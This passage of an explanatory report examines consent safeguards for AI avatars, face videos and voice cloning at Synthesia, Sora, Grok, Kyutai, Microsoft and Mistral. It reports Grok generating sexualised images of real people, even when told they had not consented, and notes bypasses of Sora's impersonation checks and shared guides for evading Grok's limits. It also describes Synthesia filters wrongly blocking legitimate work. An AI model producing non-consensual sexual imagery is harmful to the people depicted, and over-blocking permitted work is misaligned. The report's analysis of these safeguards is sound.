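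The Venezuelan videos, which appeared the following month, reached far more people. In one clip, an avatar named Noah, presenting for a fictitious channel called House of News, asked whether the country was really as badly off as the media claimed. The clip had 270,000 views on YouTube when VICE reported on it. State television hosts also played House of News clips from tweets, which let them broadcast the message without vouching for it.

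The content favoured Nicolás Maduro's government, but who ordered it is less clear. Nisos, an investigations company, concluded in *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023) that a marketing specialist with connections to government contractors had probably run the channel. Nisos found no direct link between the channel and the government, which denied any relationship with it.

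Propagandists could have made similar videos without Synthesia by hiring human presenters, though a presenter sees the script and can turn down the job. Graphika had earlier found an influence campaign in Pakistan that paid commercial script readers to present fake news reports. Graphika thought the main advantage of avatars was that they were fast and cheap, with subscriptions starting at $30 a month.

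### Why screening missed the scripts

Synthesia's rules already prohibited political content, so these were failures of enforcement. Its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, told VICE that the Burkina Faso scripts contained no explicit language and required "deep contextual understanding". Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) quotes him as saying of a Wolf News video that it was "very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation".

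He had a point about misinformation, because a moderator can't easily show that a call for cooperation between two countries is false. But a moderator can enforce a ban on political content without deciding what is true. Even one who has never heard of Traoré can tell that an appeal to support "the authorities of the transition" is political.

Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, later told AFP that there had been "a gap in our enforcement" for material that was accurate but polarising, and for exaggerated claims and propaganda. This suggests that moderators had been looking mainly for falsehoods and offensive language, and paying less attention to whether the topic was allowed.

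### What the actors had agreed to

Dan Dewhirst, a British actor, signed with Synthesia in 2021, when the pandemic had left him short of work. He worried about how much the contract allowed and consulted his agent, his union and lawyers. According to Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political propaganda?*, the company assured him that nobody would use his avatar for illegal or unsavoury purposes. Two years later, someone sent him one of the Venezuelan clips, and he told Deadline that he was "literally the face of fake news".

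Connor Yeates, another British actor, was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he accepted €4,600 for a three-year contract. His avatar was later used to promote Traoré, according to The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), an AFP report that draws on his 2024 interview with the Guardian.

Every consent check described so far would have accepted these men, because they really had agreed to be copied.

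The actors had not agreed to the messages and could not have, because nobody had written the scripts when they signed. An actor hired for an ordinary advertisement consents to the performance and the script together, but an actor who signs an avatar contract performs once, and for years afterwards strangers decide what the copy will say. Dewhirst recalled wondering, as he read the contract, what a customer might want an avatar to say that a real person would refuse to.

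A contract signed in advance can limit uses only by describing them in general terms, and any description will leave gaps. Adam Coy, a New York actor, sold a year's use of his face and voice to a different company, MCM, for $1,000. His contract ruled out pornography, alcohol and tobacco. A few months later, his partner's mother came across videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. The contract did not forbid this use. A promise to avoid anything "unsavoury" covers more, but the actor then depends on the company to decide what counts as unsavoury and to notice it in time.

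Letting actors approve each script, as some performers' licences now do, would close the gap, but it would also take away much of the speed and low cost that customers pay for. Synthesia was already producing about 10,000 videos a month in early 2023.

Many actors also have little power to demand better terms. Coy said that if he were more successful he might have been able to have "the ethical conversation" with himself. Alyssa Malchiodi, a lawyer interviewed by AFP, said her clients had not fully understood what they were agreeing to, and warned against contracts that grant broad, perpetual and irrevocable rights.

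Synthesia's terms are now better in some respects. *Synthesia launches talent experience program* (Voica, March 2025) describes three-year licences for a flat fee, with a right to opt out at any time. When an actor opts out, the company deletes the avatar so that customers cannot put it in new videos. The company also set aside $1 million in shares for some of its most popular actors.

An opt-out doesn't remove videos that are already circulating, though, and actors may have no right to get them taken down. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor whose avatar was presented as a surgeon and a gynaecologist to sell dubious cures, told AFP that his contract prevented him from having the videos removed. AFP did not name the company that had copied him.

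The company still makes some decisions on its actors' behalf. Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires customers to get consent from the person shown before using a custom avatar in a paid social media advertisement. For a stock avatar, they need written consent from Synthesia.

### Limiting news and politics to business accounts

After the Venezuelan videos, Synthesia banned all content in the style of a news report, according to a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times (2023). It also added a watermark, reviewed each video more strictly, and let moderators see whether it had rejected a user's earlier requests.

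A ban on a format is much easier to enforce than a ban on misinformation. A moderator can recognise a newsreader at a desk without knowing anything about the Venezuelan economy. But the ban also blocked honest news. By July 2024, Synthesia had relaxed it to let news organisations on its enterprise plan for large customers make news videos.

In October 2024, Synthesia also announced that only customers with an enterprise account and a custom avatar could make political videos (Voica, 2024, *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*). Enterprise customers go through a check that confirms the identity of the organisation or individual.

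The rule addresses what happened to Dewhirst and Yeates. A party that wants an avatar to praise its leader has to use the face of someone who agreed to represent the party, and Synthesia knows whose account made the video. The company no longer has to judge whether the praise is deserved. But the rule disadvantages small groups. *Political Content*, a help page by Diaz-Gomes, gives "get out and vote" as an example of a message that requires an enterprise plan. A neighbourhood charity on a cheaper plan could not make that video, however harmless it is.

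Some propaganda could still get through with a stock avatar. The same page advises customers to replace "John Doe is one of the greatest leaders in history" with a sentence saying he is "commonly regarded" as one of the country's great leaders, which Synthesia can approve with any avatar. The new wording is more neutral, but it would probably still suit a government that wanted to flatter its president.

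The case for requiring a custom avatar has also weakened. In 2024, Voica argued that custom avatars made political messages more transparent by showing which organisation or person was behind them. According to the help page, enterprise customers can now also use "Synthetic" avatars for political opinion and campaigning. If, as the name suggests, these faces are designed with AI, they don't identify anybody, so viewers might not know who the customer was, although Synthesia would.

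### Testing and wrongful blocks

By August 2024, Synthesia had assigned 10% of its staff to trust and safety work. It had also paid for an outside test, described in its *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024). Two investigators from Risky Business Solutions, one a former National Security Agency analyst, spent a month trying to make harmful videos. The system stopped every attempt at polarising news-style content and dubious cryptocurrency promotions. One video with false claims about COVID-19 got through after the testers changed it slightly. The software had flagged it, but a human moderator approved it by mistake.

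The result is encouraging, particularly because news-style propaganda had got through before. But Synthesia chose the testers and published the account itself, without saying how many attempts the testers made. The company also took part in a public test organised by NIST, the American standards agency, and says the results affirmed the strength of its moderation.

The Belgian broadcaster RTBF ran a more independent test of several AI video tools in 2026 for an investigation into scams. According to *Why we're partnering with Cinder* (Voica, 2026), Synthesia refused to make non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist content and investment scams, while several competitors made all of them. If so, the refusals protected Synthesia's actors, but scammers could still use the competitors' tools.

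Synthesia publishes yearly moderation figures, which Microsoft does not do for its custom voices. Some of the 2024 figures below come from Voica (2025), *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked by software | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Removed by software | 314,403 | 841,957 |
| Removed by human reviewers | 138,692 | 70,272 |
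| Appeals | More than 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 21.5% | About 31% |

Voica presents the 2025 appeal results as what to expect from a system that works well, but they could also be a warning. Total removals doubled, but successful appeals more than tripled, from about 1,200 to about 3,900. The software may have been making more mistakes, or the reviewers may have become more generous.

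Customers appealed only about 14 in every 1,000 removals in 2025, so the number of wrongful blocks could be much larger than the number reversed. If 5% of removals were mistakes (a rate invented for illustration), Synthesia would have wrongly blocked about 46,000 items.

None of these figures includes harmful videos that Synthesia failed to catch. The three propaganda campaigns date from late 2022 and early 2023, before most of the new rules, and how much misuse has got through since is still unknown.

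### The April 2026 changes

Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, acknowledged that Synthesia had deliberately made its early filters strict and that they had blocked legitimate work. The company was working with outside suppliers to reduce these errors. It also now lets customers edit a rejected video and submit it again. Previously, they could lose access to the video and all its earlier versions.

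That is fairer to people who make honest mistakes, but it also makes trial and error easier. In 2024, Synthesia pointed out that trying dozens of variations of a forbidden video would be expensive and slow on its platform. The one video that got through in the outside test was a slightly altered version. The company can still act on repeated violations, and in 2025 it closed 787 accounts for them.

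Custom avatars now have looser content rules than stock avatars. This makes sense when customers copy themselves, since they also write the scripts, but less sense when an employer copies an employee. The employee may find it hard to refuse the recording and even harder to object to a script later. Synthesia still bans avatars of celebrities, public figures and people who have died, so the daughter in the earlier example could not use Synthesia to recreate her father after his death.

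The biggest change concerns avatars that customers design with AI. Synthesia makes these with other companies' image models, and no one is filmed who could record consent. It therefore relies more than before on those companies' checks, alongside its own controls and testing, to block attempts to copy a real person without permission.

Synthesia's consent rule stops it from making an avatar unless the person has agreed, whereas with an image model the avatar goes ahead unless a check detects a problem. Such checks, like ElevenLabs' list of protected voices, probably work better for film stars than for private people like the father.

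HeyGen, a competitor in talking avatars, has a similar consent rule for voices. *HeyGen Voice* (Andreev, Gusev and colleagues, 2026) says that the platform requires "verified consent from the person whose voice is cloned", and that this person can ask HeyGen to remove the voice at any time. Software and human moderators also check what customers upload and generate. Someone who objects to a script can withdraw their voice altogether, but may not learn of the script until the video is already circulating.

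## Faces in consumer apps: Sora's verified likenesses and Grok's paywall

While Synthesia sells mainly to businesses, OpenAI offered face copying to the general public on 30 September 2025 with Sora, an app for putting yourself and your friends into short AI-generated videos. Sora's rules required people to record themselves before anyone could put them in a video. Three months later, users of the social network X were asking a chatbot called Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs. X's first restriction was to limit Grok's image features to paying subscribers.

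### How Sora's likeness controls worked

To appear in Sora videos, a user made a short recording of their face and voice in the app. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here*, this recording verified the user's identity and captured their likeness. Time (2025) reported that the app also ran a liveness check, which is meant to show that a real person is in front of the camera. As with Apple's Personal Voice, a stranger with a clip of the father could not simply upload it, because the recording had to be made live.

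OpenAI called the resulting copy a "cameo" and later a "character", and its owner decided who could use it. When OpenAI extended the feature to pets and invented characters, Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* listed four choices: only the owner, people the owner approved, mutual contacts, or everyone, with an option to exclude some users.

The owner could also see every video that included the character, even other people's unpublished drafts. The owner could delete or report any of these videos and withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes an optional stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to the owner's appearance.

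These controls would have helped Dan Dewhirst, the actor who learned that his avatar had been used in propaganda only when someone sent him a clip. On Sora he could have found the video himself, possibly before anyone published it. But owners had to keep checking for new videos, which would be a lot of work for anyone who let everybody use their character. The influencer and boxer Jake Paul let people make videos of him, and users showed him facing police over a fake hit-and-run and causing a scene on an aeroplane. He seemed to enjoy it, but someone who objected could delete such videos only from Sora, and not the copies that people had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

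Sora's other rules were meant to make the cameo the only way to use a real person's face. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app blocked written requests for public figures, blocked videos of real people who had not consented through a cameo, and restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people.

OpenAI tested its content filters on thousands of prompts designed to get past them. For sexual content involving someone's likeness, the filters stopped 98.4% of unsafe material and allowed 97.6% of acceptable material. The system card gives no equivalent figure for how often Sora produced a recognisable person who had never made a cameo.

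### Where the protection failed

The actor Bryan Cranston had not opted in, but his face and voice appeared in Sora videos during the invitation-only launch. He reported this to his union, SAG-AFTRA, which published a joint statement with him, OpenAI and several talent agencies on 20 October 2025 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). OpenAI expressed regret for what it called "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards against copying voices and likenesses. It also promised to deal with complaints quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*.

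The people making these videos never had to go through the live capture, so it did not fail here. The model had presumably learned what Cranston looked and sounded like from its training data, which included publicly available material from the internet. The filters that should have blocked requests for his likeness missed some of them.

A voice-cloning service usually needs a sample of the person's speech, so it can ask for consent when the user supplies one. This check doesn't work for a famous face the model can already produce from a written description. The father was probably safer than Cranston in this respect, since the model is unlikely to have learned an unknown man's face well enough to reproduce it.

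*OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that two large talent agencies had opted their clients out of Sora earlier that month. OpenAI's rule required people to opt in, so opting out should have been unnecessary. The agencies evidently did not want to rely on that rule, although one of them was also worried about its clients' intellectual property.

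The videos of Martin Luther King Jr. exposed a gap in the rule, because King died in 1968 and could neither record a cameo nor refuse to. His daughter Bernice King objected to the videos and wrote that many of them "never rose to the level of free speech". On 17 October, OpenAI paused videos of King and announced that the authorised representatives or estates of public figures could ask it to exclude those figures. It maintained that depicting historical figures involved free speech interests.

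OpenAI therefore required living people to opt in but left the families of dead public figures to opt out. Opting out works for the King estate, which has the standing to negotiate a joint statement with OpenAI. Less prominent families would first have to discover that the videos existed. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI also cracked down on videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers, only after protests from family estates and the actors' union.

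Requiring permission for everyone who has died would cause problems too, because a teacher could not make a video of Abraham Lincoln without finding someone entitled to speak for him. A reasonable compromise might require permission only for people who died recently, but it would still need a cut-off date and a rule for which relative can give permission. The law on likeness after death also varies between American states.

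The identity check also had weaknesses, according to the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, which told Time it had bypassed Sora's safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours.

### Animating a photograph on the user's word

In its post of 23 March 2026, OpenAI said it was letting users make videos from photographs of family and friends. Users had to attest that they had the consent of the people shown and the right to upload the picture. OpenAI had restricted such uploads at launch.

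Sora now had two standards for proof of consent. A user who wanted a reusable character of a friend needed the friend to make a live recording, but could animate the friend's photograph by declaring that the friend had agreed. A declaration is much more convenient, especially for a group photograph of, say, eight relatives, who would otherwise each have to make a recording.

OpenAI compensated for the weaker proof with tighter limits on content. It said that it applied stricter safeguards to videos made from photographs of people than to those made with characters, that it applied stricter ones still to pictures of children, and that shared videos would always carry a watermark. Allowing less when the evidence of consent is weaker is sensible, but a harmless-looking video can still upset the person in it or mislead people about what that person did.

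The people in the photographs also seem to have had less control afterwards. OpenAI described seeing drafts, deleting videos and withdrawing permission as rights of character owners. Someone whose photograph a classmate had uploaded might not have a Sora account, and would probably learn of the video only if somebody shared it.

### The closure of Sora

On 24 March, the day after that post, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the version that developers could build into their own products.

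The stated reasons for discontinuing Sora were commercial. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that OpenAI wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer projects, and that the Sora research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Sora used a lot of computing power, and its downloads had fallen 45% by January. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) also cites industry sources who said it lagged behind competing video models. A planned $1 billion investment by Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters, ended before any money was paid.

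The fall in downloads makes the commercial explanation for closing the Sora app credible, although a company might prefer to blame costs rather than admit to a safety problem. OpenAI also announced a looser rule for photographs one day before closing the app, which it probably would not have done if the reason were misuse of people's likenesses. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI, complained to Field that things seemed to change only for business reasons, not because of harm.

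The closure is therefore not evidence that Sora's consent scheme either worked or failed. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people withdrew permission, how many unauthorised likenesses its filters caught, or how many complaints it received. It plans to delete users' Sora data permanently, which may make it harder to find out later.

### Grok's sexualised edits

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Around New Year 2026, any X user could ask Grok's public account there to alter a photograph. The account then posted the result publicly, often where the person pictured and their acquaintances could see it.

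Interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. The best available measures of how many were sexualised are that article's estimate for the New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had tested voice cloning tools with politicians' voices.

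| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, using two AI models and some manual checks | Random sample of 20,000, using AI-assisted analysis |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear |
| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | 3 million in 11 days |

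The gap comes at least partly from the second estimate's broader definition and longer period. Sampling error matters little for the overall total because the sample was large. It matters more for the estimate that Grok made over 23,000 sexualised images of children, which is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone would give that estimate a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging who was a child would add to the uncertainty.

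Neither estimate measured consent. Some of the adults pictured may have been invented or may have requested edits of their own pictures. But Conger and colleagues found altered images of both celebrities and everyday users, and quoted a woman demanding that someone delete a picture made without her permission.

Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed elsewhere. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. The sudden rise in these images with Grok suggests that many people who had not been using those tools made them because Grok was in front of them, easy to use and in fashion. Restricting Grok therefore probably prevents more abuse than restricting a single voice-cloning service, because someone joining in a cruel joke may not bother to look for another tool.

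### What a payment proves

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to users who paid for certain premium features. Others received a message inviting them to subscribe. Conger and colleagues report that the limit significantly reduced the number of images.

The restriction had large gaps. The Verge found that any X user could still reach Grok's editing tools by other routes, as quoted in Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns*. According to TechSpot, non-paying users could also make images in the separate Grok app, which did not post them publicly. Critics called the change "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

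The case for a paywall, as for ElevenLabs' early payment rule, is that card details make users easier to trace. TechSpot noted that X was blaming users rather than Grok for the images. A paywall fits that view because it makes users easier to hold responsible and leaves the tool much as it was.

But a successful payment shows only that somebody had access to a working card or account. The card might be stolen or belong to someone else in the household. The European Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because anyone could buy a "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check, according to *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*, an entry on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that tracks misconduct. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported that Musk is trying to overturn the fine with the American government's support.

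Even perfect identification of subscribers would not show whether the person in a photograph had consented. A man who subscribes under his real name can ask for an altered picture of his former partner, who has no chance to refuse. X's paywall required something only from the person making the request, unlike Sora, which required a live capture from the person shown.

A woman may see and report a picture that Grok posts under her own photograph, but she is much less likely to learn of one that a user makes privately in the app. Moving these pictures out of public view reduces her humiliation, which matters, but it also lowers the chance that anyone will use the payment record to find whoever made them.

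The fall in the number of images is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 users each make ten images and half of all the images are abusive. If only five users subscribe and they behave like the rest, the total falls from 1,000 images to 50, and abusive images fall from 500 to 25. Charging for access has reduced abuse, but half of the remaining images are still abusive, and the paywall has blocked harmless images at the same rate as abusive ones.

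### Restricting what Grok could produce

On 14 January, X added a restriction on what the images could show. According to DW, the company said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying subscribers. It also blocked the generation of such images where they were illegal. Image creation and editing through Grok's account remained limited to subscribers.

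This rule addressed the harm more directly because it applied to all users, whether or not they had paid. Like Microsoft's ban on simulating politicians, it applied even when the person depicted consented. It would stop a woman from making an image of herself in a bikini, but that is a small loss compared with the abuse it was meant to prevent.

Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cited reports that the app was still undressing real people in images.

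Reuters also found that Grok was still producing sexualised images when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Refusing these requests would have required no identity check or face matching, because the users had disclosed the lack of consent.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (June 2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still accessible on Grok's website. People were also openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions. In a filing for its planned stock market listing, Musk's rocket company SpaceX put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

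### The regulators' response

The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, four days after the paywall and two days before the restriction on revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026) called X's later measures "a welcome development" but continued investigating. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started looking into whether the images broke the law, and California's attorney general opened an investigation into X and xAI that week, according to The Media Leader.

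Nine months later, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) said the regulator would focus on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. By then, X had fixed a separate problem that let some users see pornography without proving their age. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a service. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explained that British law limits what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots. This limit matters because users can switch from X to the Grok app.

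The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, questions whether Europe needed another rule, since the Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. None of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok and that regulators should enforce the existing duty vigorously.

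*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of female politicians, argues for going further. It points out that the strongest European duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of this material is on small sites, often based offshore. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. That total includes pages that only advertised an undressing tool beside a politician's name or portrait, and search results for material that may no longer exist. The researchers found manipulated sexual images actually online for eight members, all women.

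Vergnolle's argument is strong for X, where one company controls both the image tool and the network that spreads its output. It is weaker for the small sites that Shultz and colleagues examined, because the strictest duties do not apply to those sites, however well regulators enforce them. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline. A deadline limits how long an image stays up, but the person shown usually still has to find and report it.

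## Open-weight models released without the part that copies voices

Because X controlled the service, it could change within days what Grok's account would produce. A developer who publishes a model's weights loses that control. Some developers have therefore tried to restrict what people can do with the model by leaving the part that copies voices out of the download.

The missing part is usually the encoder, which turns a voice sample into a numerical description. A developer can run the encoder on recordings of a few chosen speakers, then publish the descriptions with the rest of the model. Anyone who downloads the package can make those voices read any text. Neither the daughter nor the fraudster could use it to copy her father's voice, because it doesn't include the encoder needed to process his recordings.

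Withholding the part that copies voices requires no consent statement or speaker match, and it applies even when the developer doesn't know who the user is. But it blocks everyone, including people who want to copy their own voices.

### Papers without models

Earlier developers held back much more. Microsoft said its VALL-E model, described in January 2023, could copy an unfamiliar speaker from a three-second recording. That June, Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) presented a model that needed only two seconds. Voicebox made fewer word errors than VALL-E (1.9% against 5.9%) and scored higher for similarity to the original speaker (0.681 against 0.580). Meta published a paper, audio samples and details of a classifier for detecting Voicebox's output, but withheld the model and code because of "the potential risks of misuse". The Independent noted that Meta did not point to specific harms.

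Microsoft followed with VALL-E 2 in June 2024. Liu, in *VALL-E 2*, reported that on two standard collections of recordings its copies scored better than genuine speech for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. Headlines collected in OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024) called the model "too dangerous" to release. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* was milder. It acknowledged a risk of impersonation, said the company had no plans to put the model in a product or widen access, and said any real-world version should include a way to make sure the speaker approves. Microsoft was already selling voice copying to approved customers with a check of that kind, so it was withholding only a better model.

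Keeping a whole model private also denies it to people who only want a clear voice to read them the news. It doesn't keep the method private, either. Meta said it was sharing its approach so that other researchers could build on it, which presumably also helped them build systems that copy voices.

### Kyutai changes its policy

Kyutai, a French research laboratory, tried a narrower restriction in July 2025. It published a text-to-speech model that takes its voice from a 10-second sample, but withheld the encoder, which it calls a voice embedding model. Kyutai said it did this to ensure "people's voices are only cloned consensually". It provided hundreds of ready-made voices, mostly from research datasets, and invited anyone who wanted more to donate their own.

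Donating a voice this way is a large commitment. Anyone who downloads the voice can make it say anything, as customers could with Synthesia's actors, but here no moderator reads the script. A donor who later changes their mind can't get back copies already downloaded.

Kyutai's own test results suggest that withholding the encoder protected few people. The laboratory compared its model with several others on news articles in English and French, measuring how closely each copied voice matched the sample. People could already download three of the other models and use them to copy voices.

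| Model | Available to download with copying? | Similarity in English |
|---|---|---|
| CSM | Yes | 82.5 |
| Kyutai TTS | No, fixed voices only | 77.1 |
| Chatterbox | Yes | 70.3 |
| Dia | Yes | 69.7 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | No, paid service | 57.4 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | No, paid service | 48.3 |

In January 2026, Kyutai released a much smaller model, Pocket TTS, and let people copy a voice from any audio sample when they ran the model themselves. According to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, the model has 100 million parameters, needs no graphics processor and generates speech about six times faster than real time on a MacBook Air. Kyutai doesn't explain the change of policy in the documentation. With so many free alternatives available, it may have concluded that withholding the encoder no longer achieved much.

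Kyutai still requires users who want the version that copies voices to log in to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and accept terms that forbid cloning anyone "without explicit and lawful consent". It also publishes a version without voice copying. At one count, the two had similar numbers of downloads, about 32,600 with voice copying and 35,800 without.

Accepting those terms is a weak check, even for an attestation. ElevenLabs' old declaration at least concerned a particular voice, whereas a Pocket TTS user makes one promise covering every voice they will ever copy. One user of the technology forum Hacker News commented only "lol" after quoting the instructions for accepting the terms.

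People can also get the model from someone other than Kyutai. Its licence allows redistribution, and another developer has published a converted version, *mlx pocket tts*. That developer also asks users to get the speaker's permission, but Kyutai presumably can't see who downloads the converted version.

The community projects listed in Kyutai's documentation include a screen reader for web pages and an accessibility tool for games. Another is an add-on that lets players of Hogwarts Legacy talk to any named character "with their original voice". Those voices belong to actors, and the entry includes nothing about whether they agreed to this use.

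### Microsoft tries to take back VibeVoice

Microsoft, by contrast, published its model first and added restrictions later. On 25 August 2025, its researchers released VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025) describes a system in which users supply a script and a voice sample for each speaker. The release included the parts needed to copy voices, and a larger version of the model followed a day later.

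Ten days after the first release, Microsoft deleted the larger model and took down the code. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft didn't describe those uses, but the installation instructions in its *VibeVoice-TTS* now read "Disabled due to widespread misuse".

By then other people had copies. On the day of the deletion, a user posted *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup that preserved the code and linked to saved versions of the models. Two days later, the backup's maintainer announced that unofficial software for training the model further was coming soon. Microsoft had listed such software among its plans but had not released it.

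A year later the larger model was still easy to find. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* offers it in a format that works with widely used software. Microsoft's own withdrawal was also incomplete, because its *VibeVoice-1.5B* still provided the smaller model's weights in August 2026.

Microsoft first said it was disabling the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Because copies were in circulation, it could never have met that condition by changing its own page. Microsoft later revised the statement, dropping the condition and saying only that it had removed the code.

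The withdrawal may still have done some good. It ended Microsoft's support for the larger model and probably put off casual users who would have followed the official instructions but not searched for a backup. But Microsoft couldn't take back copies that people had already downloaded. Speechify was able to switch off its old consent method for every developer on a date it chose, because those developers depended on its servers.

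Microsoft was more careful with its next model, *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, released in December 2025. The model starts speaking about 0.3 seconds after it receives text. Microsoft removed the component that would let users describe new voices and supplied fixed voices instead. The software also adds a hidden watermark and a spoken notice that AI generated the audio. Microsoft asked anyone who needed a custom voice to contact the team, which brought back human approval for the riskiest function.

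The terms forbid users to disable these safeguards, which suggests that Microsoft thought someone might be able to. The model still seems to be useful without voice copying, since Hugging Face counted more than 268,000 downloads in one month.

### Mistral keeps copying for its own service

The French company Mistral released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs* (2026) reported that Mistral was releasing "the full model weights", but the download lacks the encoder. According to vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model, a user who supplies a voice sample gets an error because the encoder is missing. The download includes 20 preset voices, and Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* refers anyone who wants a different voice to the company's online studio.

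On Mistral's paid service, customers can record or upload a voice and pay $0.016 per 1,000 characters of speech, according to Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026). Under the consent rule in Mistral's *Voices*, customers agree not to clone anyone without explicit permission. Mistral therefore still offers voice copying to the public, but through a service where it could, in principle, see who copies a voice and close an abuser's account.

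Mistral also gets paid there. Its launch announcement gives no safety reason for leaving out the encoder, and the licence separately reserves commercial use for paying customers. Kyutai and Microsoft said their restrictions were meant to protect against misuse, but Mistral's may owe as much to its business model. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) reported that developers on Reddit complained about the lack of custom voices.

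A comment on Hacker News reports that missing voice components can be recreated, so withholding one may only slow a skilled user down.

### How good free copying has become

The 68.4% preference for Voxtral over ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5, mentioned earlier, comes from Mistral's own test with native speakers. Mistral tested the full system, including the encoder missing from the public download, so nobody can produce those copies with the download alone.

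The result also varied widely between languages. *Voxtral TTS* reports that listeners preferred Mistral's copies 87.8% of the time in Spanish, 60.8% in English and 49.4% in Dutch. Each language had only two speakers, so each figure may partly reflect how well the system handled those two voices. Mistral also chose well-known speakers. If the model's training data included their voices, it might copy them better than it would copy the father.

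Flash v2.5 is also not the strongest paid competitor. In tests with preset voices, listeners preferred Voxtral to ElevenLabs v3 in 51% of comparisons when the developers specified an emotion. They preferred it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS in only 35.4%. Listeners do not seem to have compared Voxtral with either model using copied voices.

Models that people can download with voice copying included provide better evidence. In Microsoft's listening tests of long conversations, people preferred VibeVoice to strong commercial systems, and both sizes of that model are still available. The results described earlier for ZONOS3-Mini and for the Bengaluru patients, whose clones also came from a freely available model, support the same conclusion.

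Similarity scores are an imperfect measure of how well a model copies a voice. Kyutai's model also copies the recording quality of a sample, so a high score may partly reflect matching microphone quality. ElevenLabs v3 scored well below Voxtral on similarity, but Mistral's researchers found that it did better with human listeners than its automatic scores suggested.

Overall, free models in late 2026 copy a voice's identity about as well as paid services do. Paid services probably still lead in expressive acting and ease of use.

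### How long withholding delays copying

The dates of these releases give a rough idea of how much time a developer gains by holding a capability back.

| What the developer held back | When | Comparable free copying | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | June 2023 | By July 2025 | Two years |
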